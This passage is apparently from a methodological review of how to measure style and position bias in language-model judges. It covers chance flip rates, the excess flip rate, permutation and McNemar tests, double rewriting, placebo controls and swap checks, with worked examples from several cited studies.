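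Now let p₀ be the probability of picking the targeted answer before the edit and p₁ the probability after it. With one run of each version,

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

If the edit has no effect, p₁ equals p₀ and the formula gives the chance flip rate again. In general, it can be rearranged into a part due to chance and a part due to the edit:

expected flip rate = average of the two versions' chance flip rates + (p₁ − p₀)²

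Suppose an edit lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7. The chance flip rate is 18% for the original and 42% for the edited version, which average to 30%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 34%, only four points above that average, while the expected net shift is −20 points. If an edit pushes most items in the same direction, its effect is therefore much easier to detect in the net shift than in the flip rate.

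### What more runs per version add

Sending both versions of an item several times gives estimates of p₀ and p₁, but the estimates for a single item are rough. If a judge picks the targeted answer in five out of ten runs before the edit and seven out of ten after it, the estimated shift is 20 points, with a standard error of 21 points.

Repeated runs make the estimate of the net shift across many items more precise. In the previous section's study of 500 items, the flip rate was 12% and the net shift was 4 points. If each version has a chance flip rate of 8%, one run per version gives a margin of error of ±3.0 points. Five runs per version reduce it to ±2.0, but no number of runs could bring it below ±1.7, because the effect of the edit differs between items. Those five runs take 5,000 requests, which could instead cover 2,500 items with one run per version, for a margin of ±1.3 points.

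If more items are available, testing new ones is a better use of requests than repeating prompts. Repeats make more sense when each item is expensive, as a full debate is, or when researchers want to know which items are close calls.

Repeats also help interpret the flip rate. In this example, 12% minus 8% leaves 4%, which is the average of (p₁ − p₀)². The edit might have moved the probability by 20 points on every item, or it might have completely reversed the verdict on 4% of items and left the rest alone. One run of each version can't distinguish these cases, but ten runs of each could.

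### The excess flip rate

The excess flip rate is the flip rate under an edit minus the chance flip rate. Most studies that report it repeat only the original prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* derives what the excess flip rate measures in that case, using "cue" for whatever the edit adds to the prompt, such as an angry tone.

Let the cue change a share q of verdicts and chance change a share r. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that both change returns to its original value. If the cue and chance act independently, there are four cases. The last column uses q = 0.20 and r = 0.10.

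| Cue changes the verdict | Chance changes the verdict | Observed verdict | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same | (1 − q)(1 − r) | 72% |
| Yes | No | Changed | q(1 − r) | 18% |
| No | Yes | Changed | (1 − q)r | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | Same | qr | 2% |

The flip rate under the edit is the sum of the two middle rows, 26% in the example. Subtracting the chance flip rate of 10% leaves an excess of 16 points, although the cue changed 20% of verdicts. In general,

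excess flip rate = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r − r = q(1 − 2r)

The excess is therefore smaller than the cue's true effect whenever r is above zero. Even without independence, the excess can't be larger than q, because it equals q − 2s, where s is the share of verdicts that both the cue and chance change. Close calls are sensitive to both, so s is probably larger than independence implies and the excess smaller. In the extreme case, all of the 10% of verdicts that chance changes would be among the 20% that the cue changes, and the excess would be zero.

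Dividing the excess by 1 − 2r would recover q under independence. The researchers decided against this correction because it can overshoot when independence fails and it magnifies the noise of the least consistent judges.

The argument assumes that chance changes verdicts on edited prompts as often as on a repeated original. An edit that makes an answer confusing could violate this assumption. If the judge's verdicts start to vary on items that it used to decide the same way every time, the extra variation counts as an effect of the cue, even if the edit favours neither answer. An edit can also make verdicts more consistent. If it raises the probability of the targeted answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected flip rate between the original and edited prompts is 42%, but the chance flip rate on the original is 48%. The excess is then −6 percentage points, even though the edit raised the probability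 by 30 points.

Researchers can solve this problem by also repeating the edited version and subtracting the average of the two chance flip rates. *JudgeSense*, which tests reworded instructions, sends both wordings of each item twice to 25 judges.

Subtracting chance flips still can't recover a cue's effect when the judge is very noisy. At r = 0.5, the excess is zero regardless of the cue's effect. In a discarded pilot for *JudgeSense*, a wrongly set decoding parameter made a judge so inconsistent that the entire effect of rewording disappeared, and the output showed no sign of the mistake. *JudgeSense* therefore interprets results only for judges that agree with themselves on at least 90% of items in a task.

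### Fifteen judges and 13,251 edited prompts

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* is the most thorough application of the excess flip rate to cues in competing answers. It tests eight typed decision models and seven language models. Two of the language models are judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), and five are from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

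Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 edited prompts once. The edited prompts make up twelve tests, nine from CALM and three new ones. Only two of the tests change style, one by altering emotional tone and the other by adding redundant sentences.

Chance flip rates varied widely. On the items taken from preference data, five decision models never changed a verdict when the prompt was repeated, while a sixth, Solar Decide, changed 9.5%. The 2026 language models changed between 1.8% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 9.3% (Claude Haiku 5.5). On mathematics and science questions, no judge changed more than 3%. A chance flip rate measured on one set of items therefore can't be used for another, and the study calculates the rate separately for each test.

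The study sent each edited prompt only once, so it can't show whether chance flips were equally common after the edits. This matters little for decision models whose probabilities hardly change between runs, but more for judges such as Haiku.

### The permutation test within items

An excess above zero can itself arise by chance. To test for this, the researchers used the fact that an edit without any effect is just another repetition of the prompt. In the test of emotional tone, most items have eight edited versions, because there are two answers and four tones. The judge has then given ten verdicts per item: one on the first sending of the original, one on the repetition and eight on the edited versions. The first verdict stays fixed as the reference, and the test proceeds as follows:

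1. For each item, draw at random which of the other nine verdicts plays the part of the repetition. The remaining eight count as verdicts on edited prompts.
2. Recalculate the excess flip rate over all items.
3. Do this 10,000 times, to see which values arise when the labels mean nothing.
4. Count the shuffles whose excess is at least as far from zero as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value.

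The shuffling stays within items because some items are closer calls than others. Moving verdicts between items would mix these differences with the effect of the edit.

With a single edited version per item, the procedure reduces to an exact McNemar test. Suppose that, in the study of 500 items, the edit changed 60 verdicts and a repetition of the original changed 40, with 15 items in both groups. The edit alone then changed 45 verdicts and the repetition alone changed 25. Each shuffle swaps the two labels on an item with probability one half, so the p-value is the probability that 70 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 45 to 25, which is about .02. This test compares the edit with a repetition, whereas the test in the previous section compared changes towards the edited answer with changes away from it.

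The researchers report a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 points, their smallest effect of interest. At that threshold, the cue changes five verdicts in 100 beyond chance. For the decision models, the excess was significant in 81 of the 88 combinations of a model and a test in which the verdict should stay the same, even after a correction for the number of tests, but only 43 met the stricter standard. When a judge almost never changes its verdict by chance, a few changes are enough for significance.

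The 5-point threshold is a matter of judgment, so the study also reports results for 2 and 10 points. All eight decision models remain biased by emotional tone at each threshold.

### Which cues changed verdicts

Each decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and each 2026 language model in three to five. The table gives each group's lowest and highest excess for some of the tests, in percentage points, with the number of biased judges in brackets.

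| Cue | Eight decision models | Five language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 24 to 39 (8) | 29 to 38 (5) |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 (7) | 26 to 35 (5) |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 (3) | 10 to 19 (5) |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 10 (1) | 0 to 3 (0) |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3 to 27 (5) | 1 to 6 (0) |
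| Note about a social identity | 2 to 9 (1) | 0 to 2 (0) |
| Neutral note | 2 to 5 (0) | −1 to 2 (0) |

Emotional tone was the only cue that biased all 15 judges, including the two from 2024. Almost all of the effect came from prompts in which the better answer was the emotional one. On those prompts, the median decision model chose the better answer 42% of the time, down from 99%, and the median 2026 language model 30% of the time, down from 97%. When the worse answer was emotional, accuracy hardly changed, because the judges already preferred the better one. The excess in the table pools both placements, so it is about half as large as the effect on the better answer.

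Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful tone changed 44% of the median 2026 language model's verdicts, while rewriting it in a sad, fearful or angry tone changed 75% to 80%.

Both answers to each question reach the correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, so these numbers don't show that emotional language leads judges to endorse false answers. One of the angry rewrites begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge told to pick the more helpful answer could reasonably prefer the other one. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so the effect of tone alone is unknown.

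Adding a cue to each answer in turn also shows how judges have changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was. The 2026 language models penalised padding, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded.

### The neutral note

In one of CALM's tests, the judge sees a note that one of the assistants belongs to a social group, such as refugees. With this note, the median decision model changed between 3 and 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The excess was just as large with a control note describing the assistant as a software engineer, so for most models, adding any note at all seems to explain the effect. Kev 4B is a possible exception, with an excess of 9 points for the identity notes and 5 for the neutral one.

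Repeating a prompt can't reveal whether a judge is sensitive to the layout of the request, because the layout stays the same. Clef Flash never changed a verdict on a repeated preference item, but it changed 9% of its verdicts when the same text appeared in a different request layout. A chance flip rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that style caused every flip under a style edit.

### How chance flips alter the ranking of judges

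Subtracting chance flips can reverse a comparison between judges. Qwen3.8-27B changed 8% of its verdicts with the neutral note and about 9% when it received the identical prompt again, an excess of −1 point. Kev 4B changed 5% with the note and none on the repeat, an excess of 5 points. Kev looks more robust before the subtraction, and Qwen looks more robust after it.

Across the study, the median decision model was more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by raw flip rate, but in only three by the excess over chance flips. CALM's robustness rates also include chance flips, so they favour consistent judges in the same way.

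Solar Decide showed the fewest biases of the decision models, but its frequent chance flips widened its intervals, and the result was unclear in seven of the twelve tests. When a judge is this noisy, failing to find a bias is weak evidence that it has none.

### Close calls and confident verdicts

The verdicts that decision models gave with low probability were the easiest to change. Leaving aside tone and citations on the better answer, the cues flipped 30% of verdicts with an original probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

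A decision model's verdict is the option to which it gives the higher probability, so a model that returns 0.58 every time also gives the same verdict every time. These probabilities are therefore not the p in the formula 2p(1 − p). The median model's probability moved by only 0.003 when a prompt was repeated.

Cues often moved the probability much further. In the tests of tone, invented citations on the worse answer, and claimed majorities, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts also matter if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training.

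For most cues, a low probability is a sign that a change of presentation may flip the verdict, and a user could send such cases to a second judge. This check fails for emotional tone, which flipped about half of the verdicts with a probability above 0.9 when the better answer had it. An invented citation on the better answer flipped 14% of these high-probability verdicts.

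## Checking that an edit changes style and nothing else

Subtracting chance flips shows that an edit changed verdicts, but not which part of the edit changed them. A model that makes an answer angrier may also make it vaguer, longer or wrong, and a good judge should react to that. For example, if an answer was better because it was clear, and one of CALM's angry rewrites made it unclear, a judge would be right to switch to the other answer.

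The estimate from a paired study therefore has three parts:

estimated shift = effect of the style + effect of unintended changes + sampling error

Adding more items reduces only the sampling error. The study of 500 items found a net shift of 4 points, give or take 3. If better spelling in the edited answers caused 3 of those 4 points, the style itself would account for only 1, but a study of 50,000 items would still find a shift of about 4 points, give or take 0.3.

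Unintended changes can be very common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, told a model to lengthen scientific claims without altering what they assert. For 31 of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed. The model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something. Revising the instruction three times did not stop the model from doing this. A program that rejected sentences containing such phrases cut the number to 5 out of 46.

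### When confidence counts as content

Whether an edit changes only style depends on what the judge has to decide. Chen and colleagues say that an edit preserves content if the correct verdict stays the same under the judge's criterion. Their judges had to decide whether a claim goes further than its evidence, so removing a hedge or adding an intensifier changes the content. Most annotators agreed in 97 of 109 such cases. In the fingernail example, the judge has to pick the true answer, so adding an intensifier like "It is an indisputable fact that" changes only style, because it doesn't alter which answer is true. A judge looking for the better-supported answer would have a reason to mark an answer down for that phrase.

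*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats confidence as style. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers to sound more confident and, separately, more hesitant, and six language models reviewed the results. In one printed example, the hesitant version changes "while preserving" the research content to "while seeking to preserve" it. That is a weaker claim, and a reviewer could reasonably trust it less. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the hesitant papers scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and emphatic words raised the hesitant papers' score to 0.935, so these words account for more than half of the gap.

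### Rewriting the rewrite

A rewriting model also tends to make changes unrelated to the requested style. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Comparing an original answer with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the style with the effect of cleaner spelling. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for studies of reward models, which score answers during training. They have the rewriter change the style and then change it back, and they compare the two rewritten texts, both of which have clean spelling.

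Let x be the question, y the original answer and R the score. W is 1 if the answer has the attribute under study, such as a positive tone, and 0 if it does not. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it. The method has five steps:

1. Label each original answer W = 1 or W = 0.
2. Tell the rewriter to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Tell the rewriter to switch the attribute of the new text back.
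4. Score both rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences over all answers.

| Original answer | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the attribute (W = 0) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |
| Has the attribute (W = 1) | R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) |

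The two rows can give different averages because adding a style to plain answers is not always the reverse of removing it from styled answers. A study that edits only plain answers needs only the first row.

Some printed examples show how much the choice of comparison matters. Reber and colleagues give the scores of eight informal explanations that GPT-4o lengthened or shortened and then changed back. Four of the originals were short, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them as follows:

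| Version | Mean score of the four answers |
|---|---|
| Original, short | 0.109 |
| Lengthened | 0.138 |
| Shortened again | 0.134 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.138 − 0.109 = 0.029, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.138 − 0.134 = 0.004. Four answers are too few to say how much ArmoRM rewards length, but 0.025 of the 0.029 increase remained after GPT-4o shortened the answers again. One original began "Pros for ssd's", and both rewrites corrected this to "SSDs" and tidied the list. Length may still account for some of the remaining increase, because the final version of that list explains points that the original only names.

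### When the unwanted changes cancel

The method is exact under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions. For example, it corrects typos as often when making a text positive as when making it negative, and a second pass leaves the text no more polished than the first did. Second, the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute.

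Write the score as a(W) + b(u), where u stands for everything that the rewriter might alter by accident. Its value is u₀ in the original, u₁ after the first rewrite and u₂ after the second. For an answer that starts without the attribute,

single-rewrite estimate = a(1) − a(0) + [b(u₁) − b(u₀)]

double-rewrite estimate = a(1) − a(0) + [b(u₁) − b(u₂)]

If u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution, the second bracket averages zero, but the first does not unless the original already resembled the rewriter's own writing.

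In the experiments, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates differed for length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, and drastically for length on the informal explanations. One test used data with typos and measured the effect of starting an answer with a vowel, which should hardly matter. The double-rewrite estimate was close to zero, while the single-rewrite estimate was biased. The double-rewrite estimate had a smaller advantage in a test of helpfulness, where the researchers made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well. As they did so, a simple comparison of helpful and unhelpful answers showed a larger effect, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, the double-rewrite estimate slightly more so.

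Double rewriting can't remove a change in meaning that accompanies the change in style. When GPT-4o rewrote a description of a university degree in a negative tone, it changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the tone positive again. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both count the whole difference as an effect of sentiment. The method also fails when the attribute makes no sense for a text. For example, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes changed "the same size" to "annoyingly the same size".

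### From scores to verdicts

A verdict can replace the score. Reber and colleagues suggest showing a pairwise judge the two rewritten texts side by side, which measures its preference for one style over the other. In a debate, it is more useful to measure whether the style helps an answer beat its opponent. A researcher can keep the opposing answer fixed and collect one verdict on the styled version and one on the version that the rewriter has changed back. The researcher can then calculate the net shift and its interval and run McNemar's test as before, using the twice-rewritten text in place of the original.

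Effects are less likely to be additive for verdicts, because a share of verdicts can't go above 100%. Suppose a judge picks the targeted answer 50% of the time in its original form, 62% with the style alone, 73% with the rewriter's polish alone and 82% with both. The style adds 12 points on unpolished text. The single-rewrite estimate is 32 points and the double-rewrite estimate is 9. Double rewriting removes most of the error here, but it measures the effect of style on text that a machine has already polished.

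*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) later adapted double rewriting to test preference models, which choose between two answers. A language model first exaggerates a feature such as jargon, then rewrites the result to produce a new baseline. People also judged 100 of these pairs per feature, so the study can report both how often a preference model favours the exaggerated version and how often it disagrees with the human majority. The human judgments are useful because a preference that most readers share may be a response to quality.

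Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote each paper once in each direction, so both versions went through the rewriter the same number of times. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%. This comparison doesn't show whether the reviewer rewarded confidence or punished hesitation. Comparisons with the unedited papers suggest that reviewers mostly punished hesitation, since all six scored the hesitant versions below the originals and only two scored the confident versions above them. But the originals had never been through the rewriter, so these comparisons, like any single rewrite, mix the effect of style with the effect of being rewritten. The hesitant edit was also larger. It raised hedges per 1,000 words from 1.5 to 13.6, while the confident edit lowered them only to 0.8.

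The researchers got clearer evidence from a narrower edit. They inserted hedges into the confident versions without changing the surrounding text, and all three reviewers tested gave lower scores.

Another option is to generate new texts from the same facts instead of editing an existing text. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, extracted the methods and results from research papers and had a model write 30 abstracts of each paper in different voices, all within 15 words of the original abstract's length. The model may still select different facts for each voice.

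### Placebos, paraphrases and other controls

No single control covers every unintended change.

| Control | Confusion it removes | Confusion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit | Any added or altered text might move the verdict | The style edit may change meaning where the placebo does not |
| Plain paraphrase by the same rewriter | The rewriter's general habits | Changes that occur only when the rewriter alters the style |
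| Edit on each answer in turn | Dislike of a cue can look like accuracy if only the worse answer has it | The edit may damage a good answer more than a poor one |
| Edit on both answers | A difference in style between the answers | The edit may blur differences in content |
| Graded doses | One odd edit, or the mere presence of an edit | Changes of meaning that grow with the dose |
| Blind human checks | Changes of meaning that readers notice | Changes that the annotators' question did not cover |
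| Exclusion rules fixed in advance | Selection of edits by their results | The surviving edits may be unusual |

A placebo should match the style edit in everything except the cue being tested. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* used a software-engineer note as a placebo for notes about social identity, and found that most of their effect came from adding any note at all. For a tone edit, a placebo could replace the same number of words in the same places with neutral synonyms.

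Placebos can also expose a faulty measurement. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether language models treat applicants differently when their names suggest a different race. Some tests hid the contrast among applications of varying quality, and the researchers then asked the models what each request was for. In a multiple-choice format, the models called 70% of the hidden tests fairness tests, but they also chose this option for 74% of the placebo tests, in which all the names came from the same group. When they answered in their own words, the figures were 2% and 5%. The multiple-choice question had evidently suggested the answer, so the 70% is poor evidence that the models recognized the hidden tests.

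A plain paraphrase is a rewrite that keeps the tone. Comparing the styled rewrite with a plain paraphrase removes the effect of the rewriter's habits, as double rewriting does, because both texts have gone through the rewriter once. However, a model may change fewer words when it has to keep the tone than when it has to alter it, so researchers should check that the two edits are of similar size. Even neutral rewording can affect a judge. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the request lowered agreement on all four tasks compared with repeating the same request, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and 0.057 on the next most affected task. A similar drop in agreement after restyling the request would therefore be weak evidence that style affects the judge.

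Applying the edit to each answer in turn shows whether the judge rewards or punishes the style, and applying it to both shows whether the verdict changes even when neither answer has a stylistic advantage. For example, when Llama-3-8B changed verdicts after both answers had been hedged, the cause could have been chance or hedging that blurred the content, but not a difference in style.

If a style is applied at several strengths, a real effect of that style should grow as it gets stronger. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a note claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer swayed all eight decision models more than a note claiming 60%. The presence of a note can't explain that difference. Varying the strength is less informative for hedges, because adding hedges also weakens a text's claims.

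A study that finds no shift needs a different control, because its edits may have been too weak or its analysis too insensitive. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their data. The analysis estimated the disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and the one of 0.25 as 0.19, but its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were compatible with zero. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who found little preference for native-sounding English, told some reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. Under that instruction, GPT-5.5 gave the native-sounding version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the other version, compared with 1.3 times under the normal instructions. The edit was therefore strong enough for a biased reviewer to detect.

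Comparing several judges can help identify rewrites that need checking. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the language models' verdict flips under emotional-tone rewrites, so some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The rewrites that flipped almost every verdict may have changed more than the tone, or those items may be hard to judge. According to the study, only human judgments of the same items could distinguish between these explanations.

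### Blind checks and exclusion rules

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human readers. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the hesitant versions of papers had nine times as many hedges as the originals, yet scored 0.998 out of 1 for semantic similarity to them. A score that drops so little after such a change could easily miss a reversed claim in a long text.

Chen and colleagues used one family of language models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third to give the verdicts, so that no family assessed its own work. Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence the model had edited, what kind of edit it was or how any model had assessed it. Before collecting any verdicts, the researchers decided to exclude every kind of edit on which the annotators' agreement fell below 0.75.

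Agreement was at least 0.97 for changes of format, register and word order, but only 0.69 for padding and 0.40 for elaboration, so the last two were excluded. Of the 190 edits meant to preserve the claim, 96 remained. These changed between 3% and 8% of the judges' verdicts, depending on the kind of edit.

The annotators disagreed partly about what a claim is. After the program had removed phrases like "as is well known", one annotator still thought that 32 of 46 edits changed the claim, mostly because the edits described something more precisely. The other two almost never thought so. Averaging the three would hide this disagreement, and more annotators wouldn't settle it without a rule on whether added detail counts as content. Asking annotators whether a rewrite makes the same claim also doesn't show whether it is equally clear.

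Researchers should set exclusion rules before seeing verdicts, because they may otherwise be tempted to call an edit defective when its verdict surprises them. Dropping only the edits that produced unwelcome results would bias the estimate, even if every dropped edit was flawed.

### Mismatched citations and unequal applications

An edit can also go wrong after a model has written it well. To test authority, CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to invent a book reference, a web address and a quotation for each answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that most citations in the released file belong to other items, apparently because they were mixed up after generation. A judge that marks down an answer for citing a source on an unrelated subject may be judging well. The file therefore can't be used to test whether judges trust invented citations that fit the answer. If CALM's own runs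 used this file, its published results on authority have the same problem.

Repeating the prompt or enlarging the sample would not reveal this error. Each citation looks normal on its own, so someone has to read it next to the question and answer. The new study generated the citations again with nearly the same instructions, and some are still implausible, such as a 1994 quotation in which Nelson Mandela repeats an answer about a bird leaving its nest. The judges that avoided answers with citations may therefore have had good reason to.

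The other failure concerns which items a comparison includes. Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap that remained after correction in their main tests, but they also reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications. Under one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43. The estimated effect was −0.32, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22, which made it look as though a harmless paraphrase had made the models biased.

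The two groups of names were on different applications because the schedule for pairing names with applications contained a common factor, which limited each application to certain names. Even under the original wording, the applications assigned Black names in this subset averaged 2.96 and those assigned White names 3.39. When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. Under a new schedule that gave every application equal numbers of names from each group, the estimated effect was +0.01.

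A comparison of styles can be biased if edits in one style fail the checks more often than edits in another. In a study by Chen and colleagues, annotators confirmed all the edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but only 58% of those that turned one observation into a general rule. If a filter removes most angry rewrites of difficult questions but keeps the cheerful ones, a comparison of the two tones is partly a comparison of easy and difficult questions. Pairing each edit with its original does not prevent this, because verdicts on difficult questions may also be easier to change. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing styles only on items for which every version passed, and they can detect it by comparing verdicts on the originals of the edits that passed in each style.

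## Swapping the order of the answers

Many judges that compare two answers favour one because of its position. This position preference can distort a study of style even when the edits are flawless. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were among the first to describe it in language models. All the judges they tested had a strong position preference, and most favoured the first answer.

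The usual way to detect position bias is a swap check. The judge compares answers A and B twice, once with each answer first, and the researcher checks whether the same answer wins both times. If the judge has to pick a winner, the two comparisons have four possible outcomes.

| Winner when A comes first | Winner when B comes first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent verdict for A |
| B | B | Consistent verdict for B |
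| A | B | First place wins both times |
| B | A | Second place wins both times |

### Position consistency and preference fairness

The largest study of the problem is by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Soumik's paper has the same main title). They use two summaries. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, or one minus the flip rate under a swap. Preference fairness shows which place the inconsistent verdicts favour. Suppose that, out of n pairs, first place wins both times on f pairs and second place on s. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtract, but the weights cancel:

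raw score = s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f) = s − f

They then rescale the score so that it runs from −1, if first place always wins, to 1, if second place always wins:

preference fairness = (s − f) / n

If a judge picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders on 15 of 100 pairs, and whichever is shown second on 5, position consistency is 0.80 and preference fairness is −0.10. A judge that favors neither position has a preference fairness of zero, so a higher score does not mean a fairer judge.

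Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on 22 tasks. On MT-Bench, where the judges had to pick a winner, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The favoured position depended on both the judge and the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench, a software development benchmark (0.22).

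Inconsistency was most common when the two answers were close in quality, while prompt length hardly mattered. However, the researchers measured quality by the judges' own verdicts, and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie to avoid losing pairs of similar quality. Part of the finding is therefore automatic, since a judge that always picked the first answer would have a position consistency of zero, and all the answers would be equally good by this measure.

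In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) avoided this circularity by using human ratings of quality. Six models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of the school-text pairs in the quarter that teachers had rated furthest apart, compared with 66% in the closest quarter. When the two orders gave different verdicts, it favoured whichever text came first 97% of the time for readability, but only 3% for essay quality.

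### Position flips and chance flips

A judge that decides close calls at random will also fail the swap check. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks A when A comes second. If the two runs are independent,

probability that first place wins both times = p₁(1 − p₂)

probability that second place wins both times = p₂(1 − p₁)

The sum of the two is the expected flip rate under a swap, which includes chance flips. Chance flips cancel in their difference, which is p₁ − p₂. Chance therefore lowers position consistency but does not bias preference fairness. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict has a position consistency of 0.50 and a preference fairness of about zero.

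A preference fairness of zero doesn't prove that order is irrelevant, because a judge might favour the first answer on half of the items and the second on the rest. Researchers have to run each order at least twice to distinguish these effects from chance. They can then subtract the average chance flip rate of the two orders from the flip rate under the swap, as they would for a style edit.

The decision model Perplexity Decider has this kind of mixed preference. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, it never changed its verdict on repeats of the 439 prompts with preference data. Swapping the answers changed 8% of its verdicts, with no overall lean towards either place. Swapping changed 15% of verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B and 14% for Clef, a decision model based on it, but these rates exceeded the rate of chance flips by 6 percentage points for Qwen and 14 for Clef.

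Shi and colleagues ran a sample of prompts three times each. On MT-Bench, an average of 97% of GPT-4's runs gave the most common verdict for their prompt. With three runs and two possible verdicts, two runs of the same prompt would therefore disagree by chance about 6% of the time, which is twice the remaining 3%. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdict flipped 18% of the time. Order therefore explains most of these flips, but chance could explain about a third.

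In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small models judged with all randomness switched off. Repeating 100 prompts changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the model. Chance can't explain these flips, but they don't necessarily reflect a strong preference for one position. A judge without randomness repeats its verdict even when it rates two answers almost equally, and a slight preference for one position is enough to reverse that verdict when the answers are swapped.

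### A logistic model of position

A simple model separates the judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a place. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%:

log-odds of picking A when A comes first = θ + β

log-odds of picking A when A comes second = θ − β

Here θ is the judge's preference for A over B, whether for its content or its style, and β is the effect of being shown first. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives θ, and half the difference gives β. Since θ differs between items, fitting the model to real verdicts usually requires random effects, which let θ vary around an average.

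Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that data from a single order cannot separate θ from β. If A always comes first, the verdicts depend only on the sum θ + β, so a strong answer with no help from its position looks the same as a weak answer with a lot of help. Collecting more verdicts in the same order doesn't solve this.

They also reversed the order of the two news summaries in each of 1,000 pairs and counted how three judges' verdicts changed. The other patterns in the table include a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

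| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

When swapping the order makes Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o-mini inconsistent, they mostly favour the summary shown second. According to the fitted model, between two equally good summaries, Haiku would pick the second about 110 times as often as the first, and GPT-4o-mini about three times as often. Repeating the prompt might never have revealed Haiku's preference, since Haiku repeated almost every verdict in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

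DeepSeek's inconsistencies are much more balanced, and the model's estimate of its position preference is compatible with zero. McNemar's test on the 68 and 38 pairs gives p = .004, so DeepSeek may slightly favour the answer shown second. But this p-value is too small, because the pairs come from only 100 news articles and are not independent.

An apparent preference for a position may partly be a preference for a label, because the first answer is usually labelled A. An ordinary swap changes an answer's position and label together, so it measures their joint effect. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by combining each order of the answers with each assignment of the labels.

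### Crossing order with style

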